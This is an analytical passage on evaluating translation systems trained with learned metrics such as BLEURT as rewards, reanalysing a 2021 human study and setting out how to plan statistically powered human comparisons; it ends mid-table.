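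Gain and colleagues tested whether the source or the reference matters more to metrics that receive both. They took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with an unrelated one. For German to English, COMET's average score fell from 0.890 to 0.846 with the wrong source, and to 0.428 with the wrong reference. Across all the language pairs, the wrong reference changed the score more than ten times as much as the wrong source did. A completely wrong source is a much cruder error than those found in practice, so the ratio may not hold for ordinary errors. But it suggests that optimising for COMET with references largely means optimising for agreement with them.

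This test involved no human judges. The evidence on whether references bias people is mixed. Gain and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which the reference influenced judges who knew only the target language, and a 2017 re-examination that found no significant bias under its own conditions. Even if the bias is small, judges who work from the source provide a more independent check on a system optimised on a reference-based metric. Concern about sharing a reference is weaker when the developer optimises for a QE metric, which uses none.

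Judges also need to see the surrounding text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that raters who see isolated sentences cannot detect errors that become apparent only across sentences. Judging sentences in isolation can also produce false coverage errors. If a translator moves a detail from one sentence to the next, a judge who sees each sentence alone would record an omission in the first and an addition in the second.

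### Crowd workers and professional translators

Judging against the source requires people who know both languages, and they cost more than crowd workers. Freitag and colleagues tested what the extra money buys by having crowd workers and professional translators rate the same WMT 2020 translations on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the source and the surrounding document in view. A separate group of professionals annotated the translations with MQM. Three of the ten sets of English to German translations were by people, and linguists had reworded one of these three (the "paraphrase" below) as much as possible.

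| English to German | Crowd (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | MQM (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd's averages for the ten sets span less than half a point, while the professionals' span almost two. The crowd also placed the paraphrase below the best machine translation, whereas the professionals placed it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers preferring literal translations, which are easier to rate. From Chinese to English, the crowd gave its top score to a machine system, while both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first.

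WMT's official human ratings from that year correlated only weakly with MQM for English to German and negatively for Chinese to English. Most automatic metrics agreed with MQM better than those ratings. The Chinese-to-English figure does not isolate the effect of expertise, because WMT's crowd workers for that pair also judged against a reference. The comparison on the 0-to-6 scale isolates that effect better, but still imperfectly, because each segment had three professional ratings and only one crowd rating.

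Both tendencies matter when comparing a system before and after optimisation, because the outputs may differ only slightly. Crowd workers who give nearly everything a 5 can miss a real loss of content, and those who prefer literal wording can mark down an accurate paraphrase. Freitag and colleagues found that professionals' ratings on the 0-to-6 scale ranked systems much as MQM did, so expertise seems to matter more than format for an overall ranking. Format still matters for coverage, because a professional's single rating separates omissions from other errors no better than a crowd worker's.

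Professionals also differ in how they judge the same kinds of error. For English to German, the six MQM annotators did roughly equal shares of the work, but their average penalties for accuracy errors ranged from 0.82 to 1.55 points per segment. One recorded few accuracy errors and many cases of awkward style. If different people annotated the outputs from before and after optimisation, a difference between annotators could look like a change in adequacy.

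## The 2021 test of BLEURT as a reward

Shu and colleagues trained translation systems on BLEURT and then had crowd workers judge adequacy, coverage and fluency separately. They trained a second set of systems on smoothed BLEU, a variant of BLEU that still gives useful scores on single sentences. Both sets went through the same procedure, so a benefit specific to BLEURT should appear only in the first set.

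### Training on pairs of candidates

The systems translated into English from German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese. The Japanese texts were scientific papers, and the others came from news and the web. Training sets ranged from 608,000 sentence pairs for Romanian to 4.5 million for German. For each language, Shu and colleagues first trained a baseline in the standard way, without a reward.

They then continued training with the reward. For each source sentence, the system generated ten candidates by beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the most probable partial ones. A common way to raise the expected reward is to estimate it from the whole list, which requires the system's probability for all ten candidates. Shu and colleagues proposed a contrastive-margin loss that needs the probabilities of only two. A margin loss on two candidates has the general form

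L(θ) = max(0, m − s(Y⁺) + s(Y⁻)),

where Y⁺ is the candidate with the higher reward, Y⁻ is the one with the lower reward, and s is the logarithm of the probability that the system gives a candidate, divided by the candidate's length. Training reduces L by making Y⁺ more probable and Y⁻ less probable. Once s(Y⁺) exceeds s(Y⁻) by the margin m, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

In the invented Bonn example from the first section, the better translation ("is not running") starts with a probability of 0.30 and the clumsy one ("does not drive") with 0.50. Each has 12 words, so s is −0.100 for the better translation and −0.058 for the clumsy one. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.1 + 0.100 − 0.058, or about 0.14. When the probabilities reach 0.70 and 0.20, s is 0.104 higher for the better translation, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero.

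Shu and colleagues used a margin of 0.1 for BLEURT and 0.3 for smoothed BLEU. Every 20 iterations they measured the reward on a validation set, and they kept the version that scored highest. The stopping point for the BLEURT model therefore depended on BLEURT alone, so they could have kept a version trained past the point where people would have preferred to stop.

BLEURT was easier to train on than smoothed BLEU, as expected. Beam search tends to produce candidates that differ by only a few words. If none of those words occurs in the reference, smoothed BLEU gives the candidates the same score, and the system learns nothing from them. BLEURT usually scores them differently. Its validation score rose steadily during training, while smoothed BLEU's was less stable.

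Shu and colleagues also compared BLEU and BLEURT on the baseline's four most probable candidates for each sentence. The baseline's own probabilities had almost no correlation with either metric, and BLEURT correlated only weakly with BLEU. They took this as a sign that optimising a good metric could improve the system a lot. But a metric that is mostly noise on near-identical candidates would also show weak correlations. They had no human ratings of these candidates, so the low correlations are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

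### How large the gain in BLEURT was

| Translation from | Metric | Baseline | Smoothed-BLEU model | BLEURT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | BLEU | 30.21 | 30.98 | 28.94 |
| | BLEURT | 0.167 | 0.164 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | BLEU | 34.11 | 34.47 | 34.17 |
| | BLEURT | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Russian | BLEU | 34.20 | 35.11 | 33.07 |
| | BLEURT | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | BLEU | 28.81 | 28.92 | 20.75 |
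| | BLEURT | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.202 |

Training on BLEURT raised the BLEURT score in all four languages but lowered BLEU in three of them, with a drop of 8 points for Japanese. Training on smoothed BLEU raised BLEU by less than one point in each language.

Shu and colleagues reported the BLEURT gains as relative improvements of 18 per cent for German, 11 for Romanian, 80 for Russian and 31 for Japanese. These percentages have no clear meaning, because BLEURT has no natural zero. Its developers trained it on WMT's standardised ratings, so a score of 0 corresponds roughly to a rater's average and many outputs score below it. In the software's notes, Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing scores rather than interpreting their absolute values.

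The Russian gain of 80 per cent is so large partly because the baseline happened to score close to zero. Adding 1 to every BLEURT score would reduce the gain to 6 per cent but leave all comparisons between systems unchanged.

It is better to judge the gains against how much BLEURT scores vary from one translation to another. Shu and colleagues sampled the baselines' outputs across all the languages and found a standard deviation of 0.48. The last two columns below are calculations from their figures.

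| Translation from | Gain in BLEURT | Reported relative gain | Relative gain if every score were 1 higher | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.028 | 18% | 2.4% | 0.06 |
| Romanian | 0.008 | 11% | 0.7% | 0.02 |
| Russian | 0.069 | 80% | 6.4% | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.048 | 31% | 4.2% | 0.10 |

In the three languages that people later judged, the gain was between 0.06 and 0.14 standard deviations. The standard deviation of 0.48 comes from a pooled sample whose mean BLEURT score, 0.18, is higher than any of the four baseline averages. It may therefore not fit each test set exactly, but a somewhat different value would not make these gains large.

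BLEURT's units also give a rough idea of how large an improvement raters should have seen. Because the metric predicts standardised ratings, a gain of 0.05 means a predicted rise of 0.05 of a rater's standard deviation. If a rater's scores on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points, the three gains would amount to between 0.6 and 1.4 points, which is a small improvement even if BLEURT's predictions were exactly right.

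### What the crowd workers preferred

Shu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and admitted only those with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate of 98 per cent. They evaluated Romanian only with automatic metrics. For each of the other three languages, the workers compared the BLEURT model, the smoothed-BLEU model and the baseline in pairs. Each comparison used 50 items, and three workers judged every item without knowing which system had produced which translation. The workers judged mainly against the reference and spent an average of 57 seconds on each job.

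For each criterion, a worker could prefer either translation or answer "neither", though the instructions discouraged it. A system won an item if at least two of the three workers preferred it. If all three answered differently, the item was dropped. The table shows the shares of the remaining items that the BLEURT model won and lost against the baseline. The other items were ties. "Adequacy" here is the relevance question, which concerned unrelated or added meaning.

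| Translation from | Adequacy (win–loss) | Coverage (win–loss) | Fluency (win–loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21–0.19 | 0.23–0.12 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Russian | 0.26–0.19 | 0.25–0.18 | 0.22–0.22 |
| Japanese | 0.26–0.29 | 0.22–0.20 | 0.24–0.22 |
| Combined | 0.24–0.22 | 0.23–0.17 | 0.21–0.21 |

More than half of the combined items were ties on every criterion. Fluency did not change, and the BLEURT model's small lead on adequacy came from German and Russian. Coverage was the only criterion on which it led in all three languages. Shu and colleagues called the adequacy results uneven but wrote that the evaluation gives "a clear sign that the BLEURT training improves the coverage".

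The pattern is a little surprising given how BLEURT was trained. Sellam and colleagues explain that most of its human training data came from a question about how adequately the output expresses the meaning of the reference, so in principle BLEURT should measure adequacy. They add that raters' answers also tended to follow fluency. Because the question covers missing as well as wrong content, a gain in coverage would be plausible, but so would a gain in adequacy or fluency, and neither of those is visible here.

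Between ordinary systems, a drop of 8 BLEU points would usually mean much worse translations. In Google's 2016 evaluation, for example, a difference of 3.35 points between two French systems went with a clear difference in human scores. The Japanese BLEURT model changed about 12 tokens (words or parts of words) per sentence, in a corpus where sentences average 26 words, yet the votes were almost even. Much of the fall in BLEU must therefore reflect different wording rather than worse translation. Shu and colleagues went further and wrote that their evaluation proves quality can improve while BLEU falls. But in Japanese, where BLEU fell furthest, the BLEURT model lost slightly more items on adequacy than it won.

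### Testing the coverage result

Shu and colleagues published no significance test with these figures, but the sign test can be applied to their table. It leaves out the ties and gives the probability that chance alone would divide the remaining items at least as unevenly as they were divided. If n items are left and the more successful system won w of them,

p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k from w to n,

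where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the same calculation as for a run of coin tosses. A split of 8 to 2 gives p = 0.11, and 9 to 1 gives p = 0.02. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

The counts and p-values here are calculated from the published shares. With 50 items for each of three languages, the combined comparison had at most 150 items, so shares of 0.23 and 0.17 correspond to about 35 wins and 26 losses on coverage. If BLEURT training had no effect on coverage, a split at least this uneven would occur in almost a third of such studies (p ≈ 0.3). With 61 decided items, significance would have required at least 39 wins to 22 losses. If any items were dropped for disagreement, the evidence is weaker still.

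For adequacy, 36 wins to 33 losses gives p ≈ 0.8.

The agreement across languages adds little evidence of a real advantage. If exact draws are ignored, a system with no real advantage would come out ahead in all three languages one time in eight. With three criteria, the chance of this happening on at least one would be about one in three if the criteria were independent. They are probably correlated, which lowers that chance somewhat.

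A further reason for doubt comes from the smoothed-BLEU model.

| Coverage, translation from | BLEURT model against baseline | Smoothed-BLEU model against baseline | BLEURT model against smoothed-BLEU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.23–0.12 | 0.23–0.09 | 0.20–0.25 |
| Russian | 0.25–0.18 | 0.26–0.26 | 0.27–0.15 |
| Japanese | 0.22–0.20 | 0.16–0.13 | 0.29–0.26 |
| Combined | 0.23–0.17 | 0.22–0.16 | 0.25–0.22 |
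| p for the combined result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The smoothed-BLEU and BLEURT models had almost the same coverage gain over the baseline. In a direct comparison, the BLEURT model was slightly ahead overall but behind on German. The coverage gain may be due to chance. If it is real, it may have little to do with BLEURT. Both rewards compare the output with a reference and tend to penalise outputs that leave out part of it, so either could train a system to omit less.

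The model trained on smoothed BLEU had some of the best human results in the study. On combined adequacy it beat the baseline by 0.26 to 0.16 (p ≈ 0.08), a wider lead than the BLEURT model had in any of the combined results. The most lopsided single-language result was on German adequacy, where the smoothed-BLEU model beat the baseline by 0.29 to 0.07. Training on smoothed BLEU had slightly lowered the BLEURT score on the same German test set, from 0.167 to 0.164, so a developer who relied on BLEURT would have rejected the system that workers preferred most clearly.

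Even that German result is weak evidence, because it is the most extreme of 27 comparisons (three languages, three pairs of systems and three criteria). With that many, one or so could have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 0.05/27, or about 0.002. The German split has a p-value between 0.008 and 0.04, depending on how many items were dropped, so neither it nor any of the other 26 results passes the corrected threshold.

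The vote shares also look much like what guessing would produce. If each worker had answered "neither" 46 per cent of the time and otherwise picked a translation at random, majority voting with three-way disagreements removed would have given 22 per cent wins, 22 per cent losses and 55 per cent ties. The BLEURT model's actual figures for adequacy were 24, 22 and 54 per cent. Careful workers who disagreed about small differences could produce the same totals, so this doesn't show that the workers guessed. As a check on the workers, Shu and colleagues included a fourth comparison, between the baseline and the human references, but their table of results leaves it out. A large majority for the references would have shown that the workers could recognise a better translation when the difference was big enough.

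### The 40 translations that Shu and colleagues read

Shu and colleagues also examined some outputs themselves to see why BLEURT and BLEU disagreed. They drew ten translations for each of the four languages from cases where the BLEURT model had raised the BLEURT score by at least 0.3 and lowered smoothed BLEU by at least 3 per cent. They judged 25 of the 40 to be better than the baseline's version, 10 about as good and 5 worse.

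In one of the better cases, the reference had "recent scientific achievements". The baseline wrote "modern scientific breakthroughs" and the BLEURT model wrote "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer in meaning but shares no additional content word with the reference. Such a change doesn't raise the BLEU score. Of the 25 improvements, 16 were in meaning, like this one, 6 were in word order, and 3 were in coverage. These counts are hard to reconcile with the claim that BLEURT training helps coverage most, though both could be true given the small sample and how it was selected.

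A split of 25 to 5 is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0003), but the translations were unusual. An increase of 0.3 in BLEURT is more than four times the average gain for Russian and more than ten times the average for German. Because the sample contains the cases with the largest gains and none where the score fell, it cannot show whether the average output improved. Shu and colleagues were also judging their own system, and they describe no blinding for this part of the work. Their reading suggests that a large rise in BLEURT often goes with a better translation but does not guarantee one, since they saw no improvement in 15 of the 40 cases.

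They also found some erratic scores, mostly around rare words, and constructed an example to show this. In the reference, Billy Donovan will be the sixth coach of Zach LaVine, a basketball player. In one translation he is the fifth coach of "Zach Curry", and in the other he is the fifth coach of "Zach Bryant". The two are equally wrong, but BLEURT scores the first 0.164 and the second 0.008. That gap of 0.156 is more than twice the largest average gain in the study. Such errors can cancel out over thousands of sentences, but a system trained on pairs of candidates would learn to prefer "Curry" to "Bryant".

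### No collapse, but no proven gain

Training with BLEURT as the reward did not produce the meaningless word sequences that Shu and colleagues had feared. If it had, workers would have voted heavily for the baseline, and they did not do so in any language. The conclusion that reward training was "not simply hacking the metric model" is fair for these systems.

The optimisation was mild, however. Training converged within one or two passes through the data, and the systems learned only from candidates to which they already assigned high probability, so they had few chances to encounter strange text that BLEURT overrates. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, later showed that such text exists and that training can lead systems to produce it.

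Shu and colleagues also concluded that BLEURT training brought a meaningful improvement, but their data neither confirm this nor rule it out. Among the items where workers had a preference on coverage, the BLEURT model won 57 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 45 to 69. That range includes both a useful gain and a small loss. Fifty items per language were too few to distinguish between them, particularly when BLEURT itself predicted such a small change.

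## Designing a human comparison that can detect the gain

The 2021 test of BLEURT as a reward was too small to show whether coverage had improved. A clearer answer requires more items, comparison systems that rule out other explanations, and raters who can be shown to notice a missing clause. The developer has to settle most of this before rating begins.

### The claim and the criteria

A testable claim needs to specify the texts, the two systems, the question for the raters and the result that would count as a gain. For example, the claim could be that raters asked which output keeps more of the content of a German news article will choose the optimised model more often than its starting point. Adequacy needs a separate question about wrong or added meaning, so that a missing clause lowers only the coverage score.

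*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends that researchers write an analysis plan and calculate the sample size before they collect ratings. It warns that anyone who keeps adding data until the result is significant will always get there eventually. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for recording such experiments, has fields for the power calculation, the script used for it, and the number and kind of raters.

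The plan should also state the smallest gain worth detecting. An earlier study's result is a poor substitute if that study was small.

### Three comparison systems

The main comparison is with the unoptimised model. This should be the exact version from which reward optimisation started, run with the same search settings, so that differences in architecture, original training data or decoding cannot explain the result. Any further training might still have helped as much.

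A **model optimised for a different reward** deals with that possibility. It should start from the same version and receive the same source texts, number of training steps and amount of tuning. The smoothed-BLEU model played this role in 2021. Raters should also compare the two optimised models directly, because the difference between them may be negligible even if one beats the baseline significantly and the other narrowly fails to.

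The third comparison tests the raters, who may report no difference because they cannot see one. Raters can no longer safely be assumed to prefer a human reference to a machine translation, so a human reference is no longer the natural choice for this test. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs.

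A **deliberately damaged output** is a better check, because the developer knows what is wrong with it. In the translation about the train to Bonn, the developer can delete "because of the storm" to test coverage, or change "storm" to "strike" to test adequacy. The raters see these items mixed in with the others. If they mark the deletion as an adequacy error instead of a coverage error, they have misunderstood the questions. With 100 damaged items and a detection rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

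This check works better for assessing the whole group of raters than for excluding individuals. Kocmi and colleagues left quality-control items out of the 2025 evaluation because the items took up annotation time and were unreliable. Instead, they gave every annotator for a language pair the same control task, which let them estimate how strict and reliable each one was.

### Checkpoints at rising strength

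A comparison at a single strength of optimisation cannot show whether a model has yet to reach its peak or has already passed it. The developer should save several versions during training, including at least one well past the point where training would normally stop. The distance d from the section on over-optimisation is a convenient measure of optimisation strength within a single training run. In metric-based selection, the developer can vary the number of candidates instead.

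Suppose people compare four checkpoints with the unoptimised model. A checkpoint's net lead is the percentage of items it wins minus the percentage it loses. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Distance d | Metric gain | Net lead on adequacy | Net lead on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | +3 | +4 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | +6 | +5 |
| 1.5 | 0.06 | +6 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.08 | +2 | −7 |

A study of only the last checkpoint would find a small gain in adequacy and a loss of coverage. The developer would not learn that a less strongly optimised version improved both.

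The checkpoint that raters score highest will tend to look better than it is, for the same reason that the best of n candidates does. Suppose that five checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and raters judge each on a separate set of 870 items, 40 per cent of them decided. Chance alone would give the best of the five an expected net lead of about 2.5 points over the baseline. The developer should therefore confirm the chosen checkpoint on new items. To test whether quality has started to fall, the plan can name one comparison in advance, such as the last checkpoint against the second.

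### Which texts to rate

A random sample of the texts the system will translate gives an unbiased estimate of the average gain on those texts. However, raters may spend much of their effort on easy sentences that both versions translate well, and evaluators have tried to avoid this.

At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues selected difficult documents in news, speech and social media, but not in the other domains, where they had too little text. They used a model that predicts translation quality from the source text alone, averaged its predictions over the paragraphs of each document, and kept the documents with the lowest averages. They then discarded garbled texts by hand. The selection favours neither system because it does not depend on their outputs. But the average gain on these difficult texts may be larger or smaller than the gain on ordinary ones.

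In a second step, annotators saw only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, measured by overlapping character sequences. This suits a competition, which needs a ranking, but it would probably overstate how much one system typically improves on another, because it leaves out the texts that both translate in much the same way.

A developer can also pick the items where the metric changed most. This is the most efficient way to find failures, since an output that scores higher on the metric but that people dislike may reveal a flaw that the system exploits. The average over these items does not estimate the overall gain, because the metric's errors are likely to be largest on them. The 40 translations that Shu and colleagues read themselves had the same limitation.

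| Sample | What its average estimates | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gain on the texts the system will translate | Testing the claim |
| Difficult | Gain on difficult texts | Comparing strong systems |
| Largest metric change | No wider average | Finding failures |

A developer can oversample the large changes and still estimate the average if they record how likely each item was to enter the sample. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 texts have large metric changes. Raters judge 400 of these and find a net lead of 20 points, then judge 450 of the other 9,000 and find a lead of 2 points. The raw average over the 850 rated texts is about 10.5 points. Weighting each group by its share of all texts gives the correct estimate, 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 points.

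Identical outputs need no rating. If the two models translate 30 per cent of a random sample identically, the developer can count those items as ties and send only the rest to the raters.

### How many items

**Statistical power** is the probability that a test detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for at least 80 per cent. For the sign test, which uses only the decided items, the number of decided items needed is approximately

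n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²,

where p is the share of decided items that the better system would win in the long run. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to a power of 80 per cent.

If the system wins 23 per cent of all items and loses 17 per cent, as the BLEURT model did on coverage, then 40 per cent are decided and p = 23/40 = 0.575. The numerator is (0.98 + 0.84 × 0.494)², or about 1.95, and the denominator is 0.075², or 0.005625, which gives about 350 decided items. Only 40 per cent of items are decided, so raters must judge about 870 in all, or about 900 for the exact sign test.

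| Share of decided items won | Decided items needed | All items, 40% decided | All items, 20% decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 780 | 1,960 | 3,910 |
| 0.575 | 350 | 870 | 1,730 |
| 0.60 | 190 | 480 | 970 |
| 0.65 | 85 | 210 | 420 |

With 60 decided items, roughly the number in 2021, the power to detect a 23 to 17 split is less than 20 per cent. A significant result requires at least 39 wins to 21, a lead of 18 items, when the expected lead is 9. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore have overstated the gain by a factor of at least two.

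Card and colleagues give a similar example, in which two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of items and one is right on 60 per cent of those, the other on 40 per cent. A test with 500 items has a power of about 25 per cent, and its significant results overstate the true difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power is nearly 80 per cent. The formula above gives 1,940 items for 80 per cent power.

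Such numbers are far larger than usual. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons on rating scales, from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference on language processing. In 69 per cent of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a median of 100 items for human evaluations of generated text.

The formula treats every item as independent and every rater as equally reliable. For a more realistic design, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The developer writes a program that generates artificial ratings with the assumed gain, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. For rating scales, their simulations also include differences between items and between raters, and the possibility that a rater favours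 one system. A simulation that treats all raters as identical can overestimate the power.

### Collecting the ratings

The same rater should judge both outputs for a source, in random order and without seeing the systems' names. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 MQM segment ratings from professional translators, covering 15 sets of English-to-German translations and 13 sets of English-to-Chinese translations. Three raters judged every document. Riley and colleagues then simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings according to different rules.

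They compared the rules by **stable ranking probability**, the share of ordered pairs of studies with the same design in which the second study confirms the first. The second confirms the first if every significant difference in the first has the same direction in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For example, if A is significantly better than B and C is significantly better than D in the first study, a second study that reverses either result does not confirm it.

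For English to German, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this probability compared with unrestricted assignment. Riley and colleagues also advise giving every rater an equal share of the work, although an unequal division did better in their English-to-Chinese data. Standardising each rater's scores helped most in designs that did not follow their other advice.

With a fixed number of ratings, one rating each on n documents gave more stable rankings than two each on n/2. A simple model shows why. Let σ_i² be the variance of the true gain across items and σ_r² the variance of a single rater's error. If k raters judge each item and the budget allows B ratings, the variance of the estimated average gain is

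(k · σ_i² + σ_r²) / B.

For a fixed total number of ratings, the variance of the estimated mean gain is smallest with one rater per item (k = 1). If the variance between raters on the same item (σ_r²) is twice the variance between items (σ_i²), using three raters per item instead of one raises the variance of the estimate by two-thirds.

Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which is compatible with this because extra ratings do help when the number of items is fixed. They were asking what a typical study of 100 items could detect. With three raters per item and typical variation between them, such a study could reliably detect only large differences, of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Riley and colleagues caution that their own advice may not carry over to non-experts. Several votes per item can make sense for crowd workers, whose individual judgements are noisier.

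Even with experts, some items need a second rater so that the developer can measure agreement. Random disagreement makes real gains harder to detect. If the optimised model is better on 65 per cent of the decided items but raters pick the wrong side a quarter of the time, its expected share of votes falls to 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575, and the number of decided items needed rises from 85 to 350.

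A study can still be useful when its raters agree little on single items. Two of Riley and colleagues' English-to-Chinese raters typically agreed only weakly on how the systems ranked on one document, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29, but over all the documents they shared, tau was 0.85. On the WMT25 control tasks, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement.

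High agreement does not guarantee a correct result either, since raters can share a preference for literal wording, as the crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study apparently did. Riley and colleagues note that stability does not guarantee correctness, because a design can give the same wrong ranking every time. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines a ranking as stable if it holds when the set of annotators changes. A developer can run a simple version of this check by leaving out one rater at a time.

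### Analysing the votes

The results should include the number of ties, because 23 wins to 17 losses with 60 ties is a much smaller improvement than 23 to 17 with none. Raters should be free to choose "no difference". If they were forced to choose and guessed on the 60 tied items, the expected split would be 53 to 47. The net lead would still be 6 points, but detecting it would take about 2,180 items instead of 870.

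Separate questions also tend to produce more ties than a question about overall quality. In their comparisons of Chinese translations, Gao, Yang and colleagues found that annotators named a winner most often when judging overall quality. A sample size based on votes on overall quality may therefore be too small for adequacy or coverage.

Segments from one document share a topic and a style, so their results are not independent. With m segments per document and a correlation of ρ between results within a document, the sample must grow by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten segments and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and 870 items become about 1,260. Rating fewer segments per document, from more documents, makes this increase smaller.

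The test also has to account for the grouping. Riley and colleagues used a permutation test, which estimates how large a difference would arise if the system names were interchangeable. For each document, they randomly decided whether to swap the two systems' names and applied any swap to all the document's segments together. They then recalculated the difference in average score, and repeated the whole process 500 times. The p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

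If a few raters make most of the judgements, their preferences can determine the result even if they judge many items. Card and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate the difference between the systems while allowing for variation between items and between raters. Having the same person judge both systems cancels out that rater's general strictness, but not a preference for one system's style.

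When a study tests several criteria, the right correction depends on the claim. If a gain in any of three criteria would count as success, each criterion adds a chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/3, and the formula then requires about 460 decided items. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

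If the claim is that adequacy and coverage both improved, both tests must succeed and neither needs a correction for multiple testing. Requiring both lowers the power, since two independent tests with 80 per cent power each will both succeed only 64 per cent of the time. Testing several checkpoints also multiplies the number of tests, so the plan should name one checkpoint and one or two criteria as decisive and treat the rest as exploratory.

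### Using the metric to save ratings

The metric can still help to estimate the human gain, even when its own average cannot be trusted. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons between translation systems. People rate both systems' outputs for L source texts. The metric scores both systems on those texts and on U further texts that nobody rates. The estimated human gain is

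gain = H_L + λ · (M_U − M_L).

H_L is the average human score difference between the systems on the rated texts. M_L and M_U are the average metric differences on the rated and unrated texts, and λ is a weight. The term in brackets corrects for chance in which texts were rated. If the metric shows a larger gain on the rated texts than on the unrated texts, the rated texts probably happened to favour the optimised system, and the correction lowers the estimate.

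Suppose H_L is 2.0 points, M_L is 0.09, M_U is 0.06 and λ is 20. The estimate is 2.0 + 20 × (0.06 − 0.09) = 1.4 points. If the metric overrates the optimised system by 0.05 on every text, M_L and M_U both rise by 0.05, so their difference doesn't change and the estimate is still 1.4 points.

A bias that varies from text to text doesn't matter either. If the rated texts are a random sample from the same source as the unrated ones, M_L and M_U have the same expected value, so the expected correction is zero for any fixed λ. This guarantee fails if the developer sends only the difficult texts to the raters, or if the unrated texts come from the system's training data, where the metric gain may be unusually large.

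The benefit is lower variance. With the best choice of λ, the share of human ratings saved at equal precision is

saving = r² · U / (L + U),

where r is the correlation between the human score difference and the metric score difference on the same text. When U is much larger than L, the saving is close to r². With r = 0.4 it is 16 per cent, so a study that needed 870 rated texts would need about 730. With ten unrated texts for each rated one, it is 14.5 per cent. The sign of r is irrelevant, because a metric that consistently disagrees with people is informative once λ is negative.

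Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024. They drew small samples from each set and treated the full set's average as the truth. With GEMBA, a metric based on a large language model, nominal 95 per cent intervals from the metric alone contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. Intervals that combined the metric with human ratings contained it close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. The usual test can give too many false positives in small samples, and a permutation test was more reliable. They acknowledge that they did not model disagreement between annotators.

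Those data came from competing systems, so the correlation may be too high for comparing a model before and after reward optimisation. Competing systems can differ by serious errors that both people and metrics detect, while the outputs of a model and its optimised version may differ in only a few words. Optimisation also trains the model to raise the metric, so part of the score difference may reflect the metric's errors. Once optimisation goes past the point where quality as judged by humans peaks, r could be close to zero or negative.

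A developer who plans for r = 0.4 when the true value is 0.1 saves 1 per cent instead of 16. With 730 rated texts, the power is then about 73 per cent instead of 80. If the developer also borrows λ from the other systems, and the spread of the score differences is similar, the variance is about 8 per cent higher than with the human ratings alone. The estimate remains unbiased.

The developer should therefore estimate r from ratings of the optimised model and its baseline, and re-estimate it for each checkpoint. A pilot with 100 texts gives only a rough estimate. If it finds r = 0.4, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.24 and 0.56, corresponding to savings of 6 to 31 per cent, so it is safer to plan for the low end.

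### Deciding

A result is "up" if the confidence interval for the net lead lies above zero and "down" if it lies below. It is "flat" only if the whole interval falls within a margin the developer chose in advance as negligible. An interval that includes both zero and a worthwhile gain is inconclusive.

With 870 items and 40 per cent decided, the 95 per cent interval extends about 4.2 points either side of the observed lead. If the margin is 6 points, the developer can call the result flat only if the observed lead is within 1.8 points of zero. A study needs about 1,170 items to have an 80 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion when there is no true difference.

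The table applies only if the raters noticed the damaged outputs. A flat metric is most likely when the evaluation uses a different metric from the reward, or when optimisation has barely changed the model.

| Human result | Metric up | Metric flat |
|---|---|---|
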